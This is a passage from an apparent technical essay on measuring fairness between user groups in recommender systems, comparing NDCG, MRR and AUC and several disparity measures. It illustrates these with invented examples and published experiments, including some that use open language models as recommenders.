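Suppose a user's test data contain one film with grade 3 ("loved it") and one with grade 1 ("fine"), and the recommender ranks the fine film first and the loved one second. With yes/no credit the NDCG is 1, because both liked films are at the top. If the credit equals the grade, the NDCG is (1 + 3 × 0.631)/(3 + 0.631) = 0.80. Many researchers instead set the credit to 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, which gives credits of 7 and 1 and an NDCG of 0.71. If the recommender uses this order for every user in one group and puts the loved film first for every user in another, the NDCG gap between the groups is 0 with yes/no credit, 0.20 with the grade as credit, and 0.29 with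 the exponential formula.

Graded credit also makes the comparison depend on people's rating habits. If a second user feels the same about the two films but gives top marks to everything, both films have grade 3, either order is ideal and the NDCG is 1. A group of generous raters can therefore score higher than a group of stricter raters with the same tastes and the same lists.

The relevance grades in NDCG have to come from the users. Guo and colleagues describe NDCG with the exponential formula but define an item's grade as the model's predicted score for it. The model sorts its list by that score, so if the ideal list used it too, every user would have an NDCG of 1. Their experiments presumably used the users' recorded choices, but a reader who implemented the formula as printed could find no gap between any user groups.

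### Whether reciprocal ranks may be averaged

MRR averages reciprocal ranks, so MRR gaps between user groups are meaningless if reciprocal ranks cannot be averaged. Fuhr (2018), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, a paper about research on search engines, says that MRR violates basic requirements for a metric. Going from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, and so does going from rank 2 to finding nothing. Fuhr concludes that reciprocal ranks put results in order from better to worse, but that the distances between them carry no information.

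The argument relies on a classification of measurement scales that the psychologist S. S. Stevens published in 1946. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values is meaningful. If a patient rates their pain as eight yesterday and four today, the pain has decreased, but it hasn't necessarily halved. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts anywhere on the scale. Stevens allowed medians for ordinal scales but averages only for interval scales.

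Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) explain in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that a statement about measurements should remain true when an equally legitimate scale replaces the one in use. They list five temperatures each for Paris and Rome. The mean is lower in Paris in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The geometric mean, which multiplies the values instead of adding them, is higher in Paris in Celsius but lower in Fahrenheit, so the comparison depends on the unit.

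MRR fails this test if reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale, because any formula that keeps the same order would then be equally legitimate. For one liked item at rank r in a list of fixed length n, 1/r, 1/log2(r + 1) and the AUC formula (n − r)/(n − 1) all give the same order. Yet group A has a higher average than group B under 1/r and a lower one under the other two formulas. The median rank, which depends only on order, is 50 for A and 3 for B.

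Moffat replies that the averaged numbers are values assigned to rankings, not the rankings themselves. In the paper's main analogy, a university has four grades of professor, with weekly salaries of $700, $750, $850 and $1,000. The average salary can be calculated even though the steps between grades are unequal and nobody can compute an "average professor". Similarly, if market research showed that users would pay 1 cent for a search with the right result in first place, half a cent for second place and a third of a cent for third, the company could average those payments. For these users, the right result falling from rank 1 to rank 2 would be as bad as it falling from rank 2 out of the list. Moffat concludes that critics of MRR need evidence about what users value, and cites the researcher Tetsuya Sakai, who had already asked why users could never see the two drops as equal.

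Ferrante and colleagues reject the analogy. They argue that having a good reason to assign certain numbers does not give those numbers the properties of an interval scale, which requires equally spaced steps. They say the same reasoning means that the mean of the salaries cannot be computed. In *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, Moffat (2023) turns this into a quiz for readers and reports the answers Nicola Ferro gave by email. Ferro says averaging the salaries is inappropriate once it is known that no other salary levels exist. Moffat points out that if the university also paid some staff $800, $900 and $950, the levels would be evenly spaced and the objection would disappear, even though the salaries being averaged would be the same.

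The salary example favours Moffat, but it uses numbers whose meaning is already settled, since a sum of money means the same thing whatever other sums are on the payroll. MRR treats first place as worth exactly twice as much as second place. That claim needs support, which papers that report MRR as a standard metric seldom offer. Moffat accepts that such support is needed and defends only averages whose user model somebody has argued for.

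Ferrante and colleagues' remedy is to replace each possible score with its position in the ordered list of all possible scores, which makes the steps equal. With reciprocal rank cut off at 10, a hit at rank 1 then scores 1, rank 2 scores 0.9, rank 3 scores 0.8 and a miss scores 0. The invented groups change places again:

| Group | MRR@10 | MRR@10 with equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.350 | 0.350 |
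| B | 0.333 | 0.800 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Moffat considers equal steps less realistic than the original ones, since few users would mind a drop from rank 99 to rank 100 as much as a drop from rank 1 to rank 2. Ferrante and colleagues answer that the procedure is meant to make averages safe to compare while keeping the order of the original metric, not to describe users better. That is a weak defence for a fairness audit, because equal steps also imply how much better served one person is than another, and in the table they move group B from last place to first.

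Moffat reports that in November 2022 the organisers of ECIR 2023, a conference on information retrieval, sent senior reviewers guidelines stating that averages require an interval scale and that reciprocal rank is hard to interpret as one. A paper that reports MRR gaps may therefore meet a reviewer who objects to the metric itself. The same objection applies to NDCG, because its possible scores are also unevenly spaced, and earlier work by Ferrante and colleagues proposes the same conversion for it.

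MRR is harder to interpret when comparing user groups than when comparing two search engines on the same users, because the groups may value ranks differently. Moffat's defence applies to an identified set of users with known preferences, and the users in the payment example are young, hasty and looking for a single correct result. If older users read further down the list, rank 3 is worth more to them, and one formula for both groups misjudges at least one of them. An MRR gap is therefore reliable evidence of a difference in benefit only if each rank has about the same value in both groups. Researchers can also report how often each group finds a liked item in first place, since that comparison does not require this assumption.

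### Whether normalising distorts comparisons

Jeunen and colleagues object to the normalisation in NDCG. They want to predict from logged data how many likes or completed videos a new ranking would get from live users, and they prove that a version of DCG gives an unbiased estimate of this under several assumptions. The chance that a user views an item must depend only on its rank, and the user's response must not depend on the other items in the list or on earlier sessions. The old system must also have had some chance of showing every item that the new one would show.

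For a single user, dividing by the ideal DCG cannot change which of two recommenders is better, because both scores have the same divisor. The average over several users can change, and Jeunen and colleagues prove it with two users and two items. The first user values item 1 at 1 and item 2 at 0. The second values item 1 at 1 and item 2 at 2.5. One recommender shows everyone item 1, and the other shows everyone item 2:

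| Recommender | DCG, first user | DCG, second user | Average DCG | Average NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows item 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Shows item 2 | 0.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

The recommender that shows item 2 creates more total value but has the lower NDCG. The calculation divides the second user's scores by 3.5, the sum of both values. A recommender that shows one item could reach at most 2.5, but dividing by 2.5 gives averages of 0.70 and 0.50, and the recommender that shows item 2 still scores lower.

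Jeunen and colleagues also compared the metrics with live results from a video feed with over 40 million users. For the ranking system already in use on the main feed, with signals such as likes, the correlation with daily live results was 0.98 for daily DCG and −0.91 for daily NDCG. Each correlation is based on only about a week of daily values. They explain the negative sign by comparing a session with one like in two videos to a session with ten likes in a thousand. The longer session has a higher DCG because it contains more likes, but its NDCG is probably lower because its ranking is further from ideal.

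NDCG was better at detecting improvements. In 20 cases where a new system had clearly improved a live result, both metrics moved in the right direction every time, though DCG reached statistical significance more often. NDCG also limits the influence of outliers, because no user can contribute more than 1. Jeunen and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but would rather choose a better live metric and derive an offline version of it.

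Their objection concerns two recommenders and the same users. When one recommender is compared across two user groups, dividing by the ideal DCG can reverse the result even without averaging. Suppose everyone in one group has a single liked item, at rank 3, and everyone in another has five, one at rank 1 and the others outside the top five. The second group has a better top five and a higher DCG@5 (1.00 against 0.50), but a lower NDCG@5 (0.34 against 0.50), because its users have more liked items and therefore a larger ideal DCG.

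Dropping the normalisation from NDCG is a problem for fairness research because DCG rises with the number of items a person likes. If two groups both get perfect lists, but people in one group like a single item each and people in the other like five, their DCG@5 is 1.00 and 2.95. The gap is large even though the recommender could not have done better for anyone. People who like many items count for more in the total that a platform wants to predict, but a claim about equal service is about each person.

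Ferrante and colleagues object more fundamentally to metrics that depend on the number of relevant items. They argue that these metrics measure each search topic on a different scale, so averaging them over topics is like adding lengths to weights. By this reasoning, NDCG could not be averaged over a group of users in recommendation, where users take the place of topics, unless all users had the same number of liked items. Moffat disagrees with them about averaging but also prefers metrics that don't divide by a quantity based on the number of relevant items.

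For readers who want a score with a maximum of 1, Jeunen and colleagues suggest dividing a group's total DCG by its total ideal DCG. This ranks recommenders in the same order as DCG, but it gives more weight to people who liked more items. In a group of two, where one person has a single liked item at rank 1 and the other has Gus's list, the average NDCG@5 is 0.58, but dividing the totals gives 1.50/3.95 = 0.38, because Gus's list accounts for three quarters of the divisor. The most active members therefore dominate the group score, as they do when AUC is averaged over visits.

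For user-side fairness, averaging each person's NDCG is therefore still the better default, provided that the groups have similar numbers of liked items per person. A simple way to ensure this is to hide the same number of items for everyone. With one hidden item per user, as in the test by Guo and colleagues, the ideal DCG is always 1, so DCG and NDCG are identical and the dispute about the divisor no longer matters. However, the test then covers only one recorded choice per person and ignores the quality of the rest of the list.

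## Turning group scores into one disparity figure

With two user groups, the disparity is the difference between their scores. The Last.fm test by Rampisela and colleagues had 29 intersectional groups, which gives 406 pairwise differences. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, note that people find it hard to compare several models by looking at a bar for every group, so researchers use a disparity measure to condense the scores into one number. They list five such formulas that papers or software tools already use.

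The choice of disparity formula can change which model ranks first. On the Last.fm data, three different language models each ranked first on at least one of ten disparity measures calculated from the same NDCG scores.

### Absolute and relative measures

Suppose one recommender gives two groups NDCG scores of 0.40 and 0.30, and a worse one gives them 0.20 and 0.15. The difference between the two scores is an absolute measure, so it halves along with them, from 0.10 to 0.05, and the worse recommender looks twice as fair. The ratio of the lower score to the higher one is 0.75 for both recommenders, because a relative measure doesn't change when every score is halved.

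If these figures were hit rates, the difference would mean that the better-served group had ten more successful users per hundred than the other group with the first recommender and five more with the second. The ratio would mean that, with either recommender, a member of the worse-served group had three quarters of the other group's chance of success.

The table applies the common formulas to the three invented groups' NDCG over the whole list (0.465 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.601 for C), and then to the same scores halved.

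| Measure | Calculation | A, B and C | Scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | highest score minus lowest | 0.136 | 0.068 |
| Standard deviation | root of the average squared distance from the mean | 0.058 | 0.029 |
| Mean absolute difference (MAD) | average difference over all pairs of groups | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| Worst-group average | average over the lowest-scoring quarter of groups, here only A | 0.465 | 0.232 |
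| Ratio | lowest score divided by highest | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | standard deviation divided by the mean | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gini index | MAD divided by twice the mean, times (n − 1)/n for n groups | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Atkinson index | 1 minus (squared average of the square roots, divided by the mean) | 0.003 | 0.003 |

For the ratio and the worst-group average, higher is fairer. For all the others, lower is fairer.

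The range and the ratio depend only on the best-served and worst-served groups, so a group in the middle can gain or lose a lot without changing either. Splitting groups more finely never shrinks the range. If women score 0.40 overall, that is a weighted average of the scores of younger and older women, so one subgroup scores at least 0.40 and the other at most 0.40. A range over 29 intersectional groups is therefore at least as large as the range between women and men in the same data.

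The standard deviation and MAD take every group into account. The standard deviation squares the distances from the mean, so one group far from the rest has a large effect. MAD here means the average absolute difference between pairs of groups, which is 0.091 for the three groups. Lum and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean, which is 0.053. The formula for the pairwise version in Rampisela's thesis gives half the average difference, but the published results match the full average.

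CV and the Gini index are relative versions of the standard deviation and MAD. The highest possible Gini index for n groups is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.97 for 29. A Gini index for gender is therefore not directly comparable with one for intersectional groups.

Economists developed the Atkinson index to measure income inequality. One version averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. This equals the mean when all scores are equal and is lower otherwise, and the index is the difference divided by the mean. Using the square root corresponds to setting a parameter called inequality aversion to 0.5. Higher values give low scores more weight, but at 1 or above the formula fails if any score is zero, as individual users' scores often are.

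An absolute measure can make a useless recommender look fair. Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues (2019), in *Recommender Systems Fairness Evaluation via Generalized Cross Entropy*, sorted about a thousand Amazon customers into four groups by how many products they had rated, and tested seven recommenders on them. A recommender that suggested products at random had an NDCG@10 of zero for three groups and 0.0005 for the most active customers, and its MAD of 0.0003 was the lowest of the seven. The nearest-neighbour method that scored highest for all four groups, from 0.0031 to 0.0053, had the highest MAD, 0.0012. By the Gini index, the random recommender is the less fair of the two. Only one group had a score above zero, which gives an index of 0.75, the maximum for four groups.

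Relative measures still reward levelling down. If the scores 0.40 and 0.30 become 0.30 and 0.30, the groups are equal by every measure, although nobody is better off. If they become 0.60 and 0.35, both groups gain, but the difference grows from 0.10 to 0.25 and the ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.58. The worst-group average stays at 0.30 in the first case and rises to 0.35 in the second, so it is a useful companion to the other measures. By itself, it does not show how much better the other groups are doing.

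### Ratios of AUC

Dividing one score by another makes sense only if zero means none of the quantity being measured. Temperatures in Celsius fail this condition, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. AUC fails it too, because a randomly shuffled list scores 0.5 on average.

The ratio of two groups' AUCs can understate the disparity between them because a random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5 rather than 0. AUCs of 0.9 and 0.8 have a ratio of 0.89, but subtracting 0.5 from each gives 0.4 and 0.3, which have a ratio of 0.75. AUCs of 0.6 and 0.5 have a ratio of 0.83, although the second group's lists are no better than shuffled ones, and the ratio after subtraction is zero. CV and the Gini index can also understate the disparity because they divide by the mean. For AUCs of 0.9 and 0.8, the Gini index is 0.029 before subtracting 0.5 and 0.071 after.

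Rescaling does not help when a group does worse than chance. Group A's AUC of 0.350 becomes −0.150, and a ratio with a negative number has no sensible meaning. The difference is safer for AUC. With one liked item and a fixed list length, it also converts directly into places in the ranking.

NDCG and MRR have a smaller version of this problem in tests with short candidate lists. With 50 candidates and one liked item, a shuffled list has an average NDCG@10 of 0.091. If two groups score 0.40 and 0.30, the ratio of their scores is 0.75, but it falls to 0.68 after subtracting this chance score from each. When the recommender searches a catalogue of thousands of items, the chance score is so close to zero that subtracting it hardly changes the ratio.

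### The F-statistic and KL divergence

The F-statistic comes from a statistical test for differences between averages. It divides the variance between groups by the variance within them, after adjusting each for the number of groups and users:

F = (variance between groups / (number of groups − 1)) / (variance within groups / (number of users − number of groups))

Suppose two recommenders each average 0.40 for one group of 100 users and 0.30 for another. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.1 for the first recommender and 0.3 for the second, F is 49.5 for the first and 5.5 for the second. The second looks nine times fairer only because its quality varies more from person to person. F also grows with the amount of data. For the invented groups, it is 4.7 with 100 users in each group and about 48 with 1,000. This makes F useful for judging whether chance could have produced a gap,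 which a later section covers, but a poor measure of how large the gap is.

KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of shares is from another. In Rampisela's version, a group's actual share p is its average score divided by the sum of all the group averages, and its target share q is its proportion of the users:

KL = sum over groups of p × log2(p / q)

This target penalises equal service and rewards poor service for minorities. Suppose that 90 men and 10 women all get an NDCG of 0.40. The two groups have equal averages, so each has a share of 0.5, but the targets are 0.9 and 0.1, and KL is 0.74. For KL to reach zero, the men's average would have to be nine times the women's, for example 0.45 against 0.05. It is reasonable for a group with 90% of the users to receive 90% of the total benefit, but this target applies that proportion to averages.

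The effect appears in the MovieLens results. With the group sizes listed in Rampisela's thesis, a recommender that served all 12 groups equally well would have a KL divergence of 1.00. The language model Ministral-8B had the lowest score of all the runs, 0.866, so by this measure it was fairer than a perfectly equal recommender.

### Generalised cross-entropy

Equal service is not always the goal, as the example of free and paying members showed. Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *A Flexible Framework for Evaluating User and Item Fairness in Recommender Systems*, therefore propose generalised cross-entropy (GCE), which lets the operator choose the target. The operator sets a fair share for each group, and the formula compares it with the group's actual share of the total recommendation quality:

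GCE = (sum over groups of target^β × actual^(1 − β) − 1) / (β(1 − β))

The parameter β can be any number except 0 and 1, and Deldjoo and colleagues mostly set it to 2. GCE is zero when the actual shares match the targets and becomes more negative as they diverge. Rampisela and colleagues drop the minus sign, so lower values are fairer.

In a small example, Deldjoo and colleagues compare three recommenders that each suggest three items to each of three free and three paying users. One recommender favours the paying users. Its GCE is −0.095 against equal targets, but −0.003, almost perfect, against targets of one third for free users and two thirds for paying users. Another finds exactly one liked item for every user and scores 0 against equal targets.

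The remaining recommender puts as many liked items as possible in every user's three places, yet scores −0.008 against equal targets. Two of the free users have only two liked items, so the free group can get at most seven hits, while the paying group gets nine. GCE therefore rates this recommender as less fair than one that finds only one liked item for each user. Dividing each user's score by the best possible score for that user, as NDCG does, removes this problem, and the framework allows it.

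GCE's main advantage over the other measures is that evaluators can choose the target distribution, but the hardest part of using it is deciding which distribution is fair. Deldjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this decision is challenging and depends on the task. An operator could also get a perfect score by setting the target to match what the system already does.

When all groups have equal targets, GCE becomes the generalised entropy index, an inequality measure. Lum and colleagues report that IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT use this index to summarise group disparities. If β is also −1, as in the 2019 paper, the absolute value of GCE is half the square of CV. The random recommender on Amazon has a CV of 1.73 and a GCE of 1.5, the worst of the seven.

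Changing β from −1 to 2 greatly changes the result when a group scores zero. With β = 2, the formula divides by each group's actual share, so a share of zero would make the result infinite. Deldjoo and colleagues avoid this by smoothing the shares. They multiply each share by 0.95, add 0.05 × 0.0001, and then rescale the shares to sum to 1. A group that scores zero ends up with a share of about five millionths, and dividing by that still produces a very large value.

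Rampisela and colleagues used the same constants. With these, each group that scores zero adds about 113 to GCE in a test with 29 groups and about 660 in a test with 12. Raising the constant 0.0001 to 0.001 would reduce the 113 to about 11. If five of the 29 groups scored zero and the rest scored equally, GCE would total 0.10 with β = −1, compared with 565 with β = 2.

### Ten measures on the same scores

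Rampisela and colleagues tested GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as recommenders. All four language models are openly available and were released in the second half of 2024. Each prompt listed up to 20 of a user's earlier choices, half of them presented as examples of good recommendations, and asked for ten more items. One version of the prompt referred only to "a user", while the other also gave the three sensitive attributes, for instance that the user was a woman aged 18 to 24 who worked as a writer.

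The four models and two prompts make eight runs on each of the three datasets. For every run, Rampisela and colleagues calculated NDCG@10 for each user, averaged it within the intersectional groups, and applied ten disparity measures to the results. The table shows three of the eight Last.fm runs, all with the attributes in the prompt.

| Measure on Last.fm | GLM-4 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Fairest of the eight runs |
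|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average NDCG | 0.463 | 0.415 | 0.198 | |
| Worst-group average | 0.273 | 0.265 | 0.043 | GLM-4 |
| Range | 0.604 | 0.931 | 0.331 | Qwen2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.091 | Qwen2.5 |
| MAD | 0.121 | 0.130 | 0.103 | Qwen2.5 |
| CV | 0.309 | 0.356 | 0.545 | GLM-4 |
| Gini index | 0.139 | 0.161 | 0.298 | GLM-4 |
| Atkinson index | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.017 | GLM-4, with either prompt |
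| F-statistic | 1.809 | 3.841 | 4.385 | GLM-4 |
| KL divergence | 2.783 | 3.189 | 2.318 | Qwen2.5 |
| GCE | 225.9 | 113.0 | 564.8 | Llama-3.1 |

Qwen2.5 is the fairest by all three absolute measures of inequality, although it has the lowest NDCG and worst-group average of the eight runs. GLM-4 scores highest on both and is the fairest by CV, the Gini index, the Atkinson index and the F-statistic.

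Dividing the GCE values by 113 shows that five of the 29 groups scored zero with Qwen2.5, two with GLM-4 and one with Llama-3.1. Every other run on this dataset also had at least one group at zero, so the range in each run equalled the score of the best-served group, and a lower top score counted as fairer. Qwen2.5 had the smallest range because its best-served group scored only 0.331, less than the average user got from GLM-4. Some of these groups contain only one to three people, so a zero may be due to chance.

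Llama-3.1 ranks first by GCE because only one of its groups scored zero. Counting such groups is reasonable, but readers can hardly tell from a table showing "225.9" and "113.0" that this is what the number represents. A plain count of the groups at zero, with their sizes, would be clearer.

On MovieLens the measures mostly agree. GLM-4 without the attributes in its prompt has the highest NDCG (0.231) and is the fairest run by every measure except KL divergence. Its GCE is 0.028, and no group scores zero. The Ministral run already mentioned has the lowest KL divergence, even though one group scores zero and its GCE is 660.

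The results are weakest on the job data, and the metrics again disagree about which run is fairest. Between 21 and 28 of the 36 groups scored zero, depending on the run, so the worst-group average is zero for all eight runs and cannot distinguish them. By the range, standard deviation, MAD, F-statistic and KL divergence, the fairest run is GLM-4 with the attributes, which has an NDCG of 0.025 and 27 groups at zero. By CV, the Gini index, the Atkinson index and GCE, it is Qwen2.5 without the attributes, which has an NDCG of 0.050 and 21 groups at zero. It is hard to justify calling the GLM-4 run fairer, since it has a lower NDCG and more groups at zero.

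Telling the models the users' sensitive attributes made little difference overall. The main exception was Ministral on Last.fm, whose NDCG fell from 0.310 to 0.208. Rampisela and colleagues suggest that the model's relatively strong gender bias may be the reason. The standard deviation between groups barely changed (0.179 and 0.178), while CV rose from 0.625 to 0.841 and the Gini index from 0.285 to 0.358. CV and the Gini index rose because they measure differences between groups relative to the average score, which had fallen.

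Ministral on MovieLens shows the opposite pattern. Adding the attributes raised the worst-group average from 0.059 to 0.107 and NDCG slightly, from 0.200 to 0.208. The range also rose, from 0.290 to 0.500, because the best-served group gained even more. A researcher would therefore have concluded that the attributes made the model less fair from the range alone, but fairer from the worst-group average alone.

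For GLM-4 with the plain prompt, Rampisela and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation, Gini index and Atkinson index for groups based on one, two and three attributes, and disparity generally grew with each added attribute. They take this as a reason to examine intersectional groups, because a model can look fair by gender and by age but serve older women badly. Some of the growth is probably due to chance, since smaller groups have less stable averages. Like the range, Rampisela's version of the Atkinson index can never fall when researchers split groups more finely, because a split only moves inequality from within groups to between them. The standard deviation and the Gini index can fall. For example, if one group scores 0.2 and another scores 0.4, splitting the second into three groups that each score 0.4 lowers the standard deviation from 0.100 to 0.087 and the Gini index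 from 0.167 to 0.107.

### Inequality inside the groups

Groups B and C both have an average NDCG@10 of 0.500, so all the disparity measures based on group averages are zero for this pair. But every user in B scores 0.5, while half the users in C score 1 and the other half score 0.

The Atkinson index can divide inequality among individuals into a part between groups and a part within them. Rampisela's version replaces each group's average with the squared average of its members' square roots, which is lower when the members' scores are unequal, and weights the groups by size. The parts combine by multiplication:

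1 − individual index = (1 − between-group index) × (1 − within-group index)

If B and C are the same size, the replacement scores are 0.50 for B and 0.25 for C, and the between-group index is 0.029 despite the equal averages. The within-group index averages the groups' own indices, weighted by their shares of the total score. Those indices are 0 for B and 0.5 for C, so the within-group index is 0.25. The individual index is then 1 − 0.971 × 0.75 = 0.271. The generalised entropy index also splits into between-group and within-group parts, but they add up to the individual index, as *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) notes.

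In real data, most of the inequality is within groups. For GLM-4 with the attributes on Last.fm, the individual Atkinson index is 0.358 and the between-group index is 0.002. The formula gives a within-group index of about 0.357, so closing every gap between the 29 groups would have left inequality among individuals almost unchanged. For GLM-4 without the attributes on MovieLens, the individual index is 0.636 and the between-group index is 0.015. Rampisela and colleagues found that within-group inequality was higher than between-group inequality for every way of grouping the users, and almost as high as inequality across all individuals. They recommend reporting individual, between-group and within-group inequality.

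The Gini index across individuals needs careful interpretation because it can never be lower than the share of users who score zero. That share accounts for most of the 0.705 reported earlier for GLM-4 on MovieLens. On the job data, the best run by this measure had an index of 0.947, and 93.5% of its users had no hit.

The choice between absolute and relative measures matters even more for individuals than for groups. On all three datasets, the run with the lowest standard deviation across users also has the lowest NDCG, while the run with the lowest Gini index has the highest NDCG or ties for it. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast for seven conventional recommenders on four music, video and film datasets. It compares how different measures rank the recommenders using Kendall's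 τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The τ values ranged from −1 to −0.52 between the standard deviation and measures of recommendation quality, and from 0.43 to 1 between the Gini index and the same quality measures.

Their results on QK-video, a dataset of shared videos, show why. The weakest recommender found a liked video for under 4% of users. Almost everyone scored zero, so it had the lowest standard deviation of NDCG (0.054) and would count as the fairest by that measure. It also had the highest Gini index (0.973), because all the benefit went to the few users with a hit.

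Researchers cannot avoid the need for group labels by replacing group measures with individual ones. In the language-model experiment, none of the individual measures consistently ranked the eight runs in the same order as any group measure. CV between groups came closest to the individual Gini and Atkinson indices, with τ between 0.64 and 0.79, below the 0.9 minimum that Rampisela and colleagues set for treating two rankings as equivalent.

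Inequality between individuals is not necessarily unfair, either. The 2026 paper points out that some people have hardly used the service and others have narrow tastes that few items satisfy, so a recommender may do worse for them without treating them unfairly. It proposes Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), which takes the difference in score between every two users and multiplies it by how similar their past choices are. A gap therefore counts for more between two people who watched the same films than between two people with nothing in common. However, PUF is an absolute measure. On QK-video it was lowest for the recommender that failed more than 96% of users, since two similar people who both get nothing have a difference of zero.

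## When the three metrics must agree and when they can conflict

Every disparity measure starts from group scores, so its value depends on the metric behind those scores. For the three invented groups, each metric gives a different order:

| Group | Rank of the liked item | AUC | MRR | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rank 1 for 35%, rank 50 for 65% | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.465 |
| B | rank 3 for everyone | 0.959 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
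| C | rank 1 for half, rank 30 for half | 0.704 | 0.517 | 0.601 |
| Order, best to worst | | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

Yet C scores higher than A in every column, and the groups' hit rates show why no metric that rewards higher ranks could reverse that order.

### Comparing hit rates at every cut-off

When each user has one liked item, a user's score depends only on that item's rank r among the n ranked items. The score is (n − r)/(n − 1) for AUC, 1/r for reciprocal rank and 1/log2(r + 1) for NDCG, and all three fall as r grows. A group's score on a metric is the average of its users' scores, and the gap between two groups is the difference between their averages.

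Write f(r) for the score of a user whose liked item is at rank r, and let step k be the move from rank k + 1 up to rank k, which adds f(k) − f(k + 1). An item at rank r has the score of the bottom place, f(n), plus the value of every step from the bottom up to r. It has completed step k exactly when it is among the top k. The share of a group that has completed step k is therefore the group's hit rate at k, and averaging over the group gives

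group score = f(n) + sum over k from 1 to n − 1 of [f(k) − f(k + 1)] × (hit rate at k)

If both groups have lists of the same length, f(n) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

gap = sum over k from 1 to n − 1 of [f(k) − f(k + 1)] × (difference in hit rate at k)

No step has a negative value, because a higher rank never lowers the score. If one group's hit rate is at least as high as the other's at every k, no term in the sum is negative, so the other group cannot score higher on any metric of this kind. Statisticians call this relationship between the two hit-rate curves first-order stochastic dominance. In AUC, MRR and NDCG, every step up in rank raises the score, so the group with the higher curve scores strictly higher on all three unless the curves are identical.

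If the curves cross, each group is ahead at some cut-off. The hit rate at a single k is itself a metric that rewards higher ranks, since it gives 1 to items in the top k and 0 to the rest. It therefore shows the first group as better served at a k where that group leads, and the second group as better served at a k where the second leads. Adding a small enough reward for each of the other steps in rank makes every place count without changing either result. Crossing curves therefore guarantee that some metrics disagree, though AUC, MRR and NDCG may still all favour the same group.

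For the invented groups, the hit rates are:

| Group | k = 1 to 2 | k = 3 to 29 | k = 30 to 49 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 35% | 35% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

C matches or exceeds A at every k, so all three metrics must agree about that pair. B starts below both A and C and overtakes them at k = 3, so the metrics can disagree about B.

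The condition determines the order of two groups but not the size of the gap between them. C scores higher than A by 0.354 in AUC, 0.154 in MRR and 0.136 in NDCG. If two recommenders both serve C better than A, which one has the smaller gap can still depend on the metric.

Researchers can check the condition by plotting one hit-rate curve per group. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, use a related check to compare women and men. They score each list with rank-biased precision, which assumes users move on to the next item with a fixed probability, called patience. They plot both groups' scores over a range of patience values. Low patience puts nearly all the weight on first place, and raising it spreads the weight down the list. This test is weaker than comparing hit rates, because one group can score higher at every patience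 value even when the groups' hit-rate curves cross.

### Where each metric puts its weight

When the curves do cross, the result depends on how much each step is worth. For a list of 50, the table shows how the total value of all 49 steps divides up:

| Part of the list | AUC | MRR | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| From rank 2 to rank 1 | 2.0% | 51.0% | 44.8% |
| From rank 3 to rank 2 | 2.0% | 17.0% | 15.9% |
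| From rank 10 up to rank 3 | 14.3% | 23.8% | 25.6% |
| From rank 50 up to rank 10 | 81.6% | 8.2% | 13.7% |

AUC gives equal weight to every step in rank, so most of its weight falls on the lower ranks because there are more of them. In a list of 10,000 items, 99.9% of the weight is below rank 10.

These shares explain the disagreement about A and B. A's hit rate is 35 percentage points higher for the top two steps, and B's is 65 points higher for all the others. A therefore wins only if the top two steps carry more than 65% of the weight. They carry 68.0% in MRR, 60.7% in NDCG and 4.1% in AUC, so A wins only on MRR.

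C leads B by 50 points on the top two steps, B leads C by 50 points on steps 3 to 29, and the two are level after that. The top two steps have a total weight of 0.667 in MRR and 0.500 in NDCG, while steps 3 to 29 have 0.300 and 0.298, so C scores higher on both metrics. In AUC the top two steps have a total weight of 0.041 and steps 3 to 29 have 0.551, so B scores higher.

If two groups' curves cross only once, the group that leads near the top benefits most under MRR, less under NDCG and least under AUC. So when AUC and MRR both favor the same one of two such groups, NDCG does too.

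If the curves cross twice, NDCG can disagree with both AUC and MRR. Suppose that in group E the liked item is at rank 1 for 33% of users, rank 10 for 48% and rank 50 for 19%, and that in group F it is at rank 2 for 73% and rank 50 for 27%. E's curve is higher at k = 1, F's is higher from 2 to 9, and E's is higher again from 10 to 49. E scores higher on AUC (0.722 against 0.715) and MRR (0.382 against 0.370), but F scores higher on NDCG (0.508 against 0.502). Gaps this small would rarely matter in practice, but a researcher who reports only AUC and MRR cannot assume that NDCG agrees.

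### Cut-offs and several liked items

NDCG@10 and MRR@10 depend only on the hit rates at cut-offs 1 to 10. If one group has a higher hit rate at every one of these cut-offs, it also scores higher on both metrics. AUC can still be higher for the other group because it also depends on the ranking below position 10.

When a user has several liked items, the hit rate records only whether at least one of them is in the top k. The hit rates at every k are enough to determine MRR, which ignores every liked item after the first, but not AUC or NDCG, which count all of them. Rendle shows that AUC then depends on the average rank of the user's liked items.

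Suppose every user has two liked items in a list of 50, at ranks 2 and 50 in one group and ranks 3 and 4 in another. The first group has a higher MRR (0.500 against 0.333), and its hit rate is at least as high at any cutoff. But the second group has a higher NDCG (0.571 against 0.495) and AUC (0.958 against 0.490).

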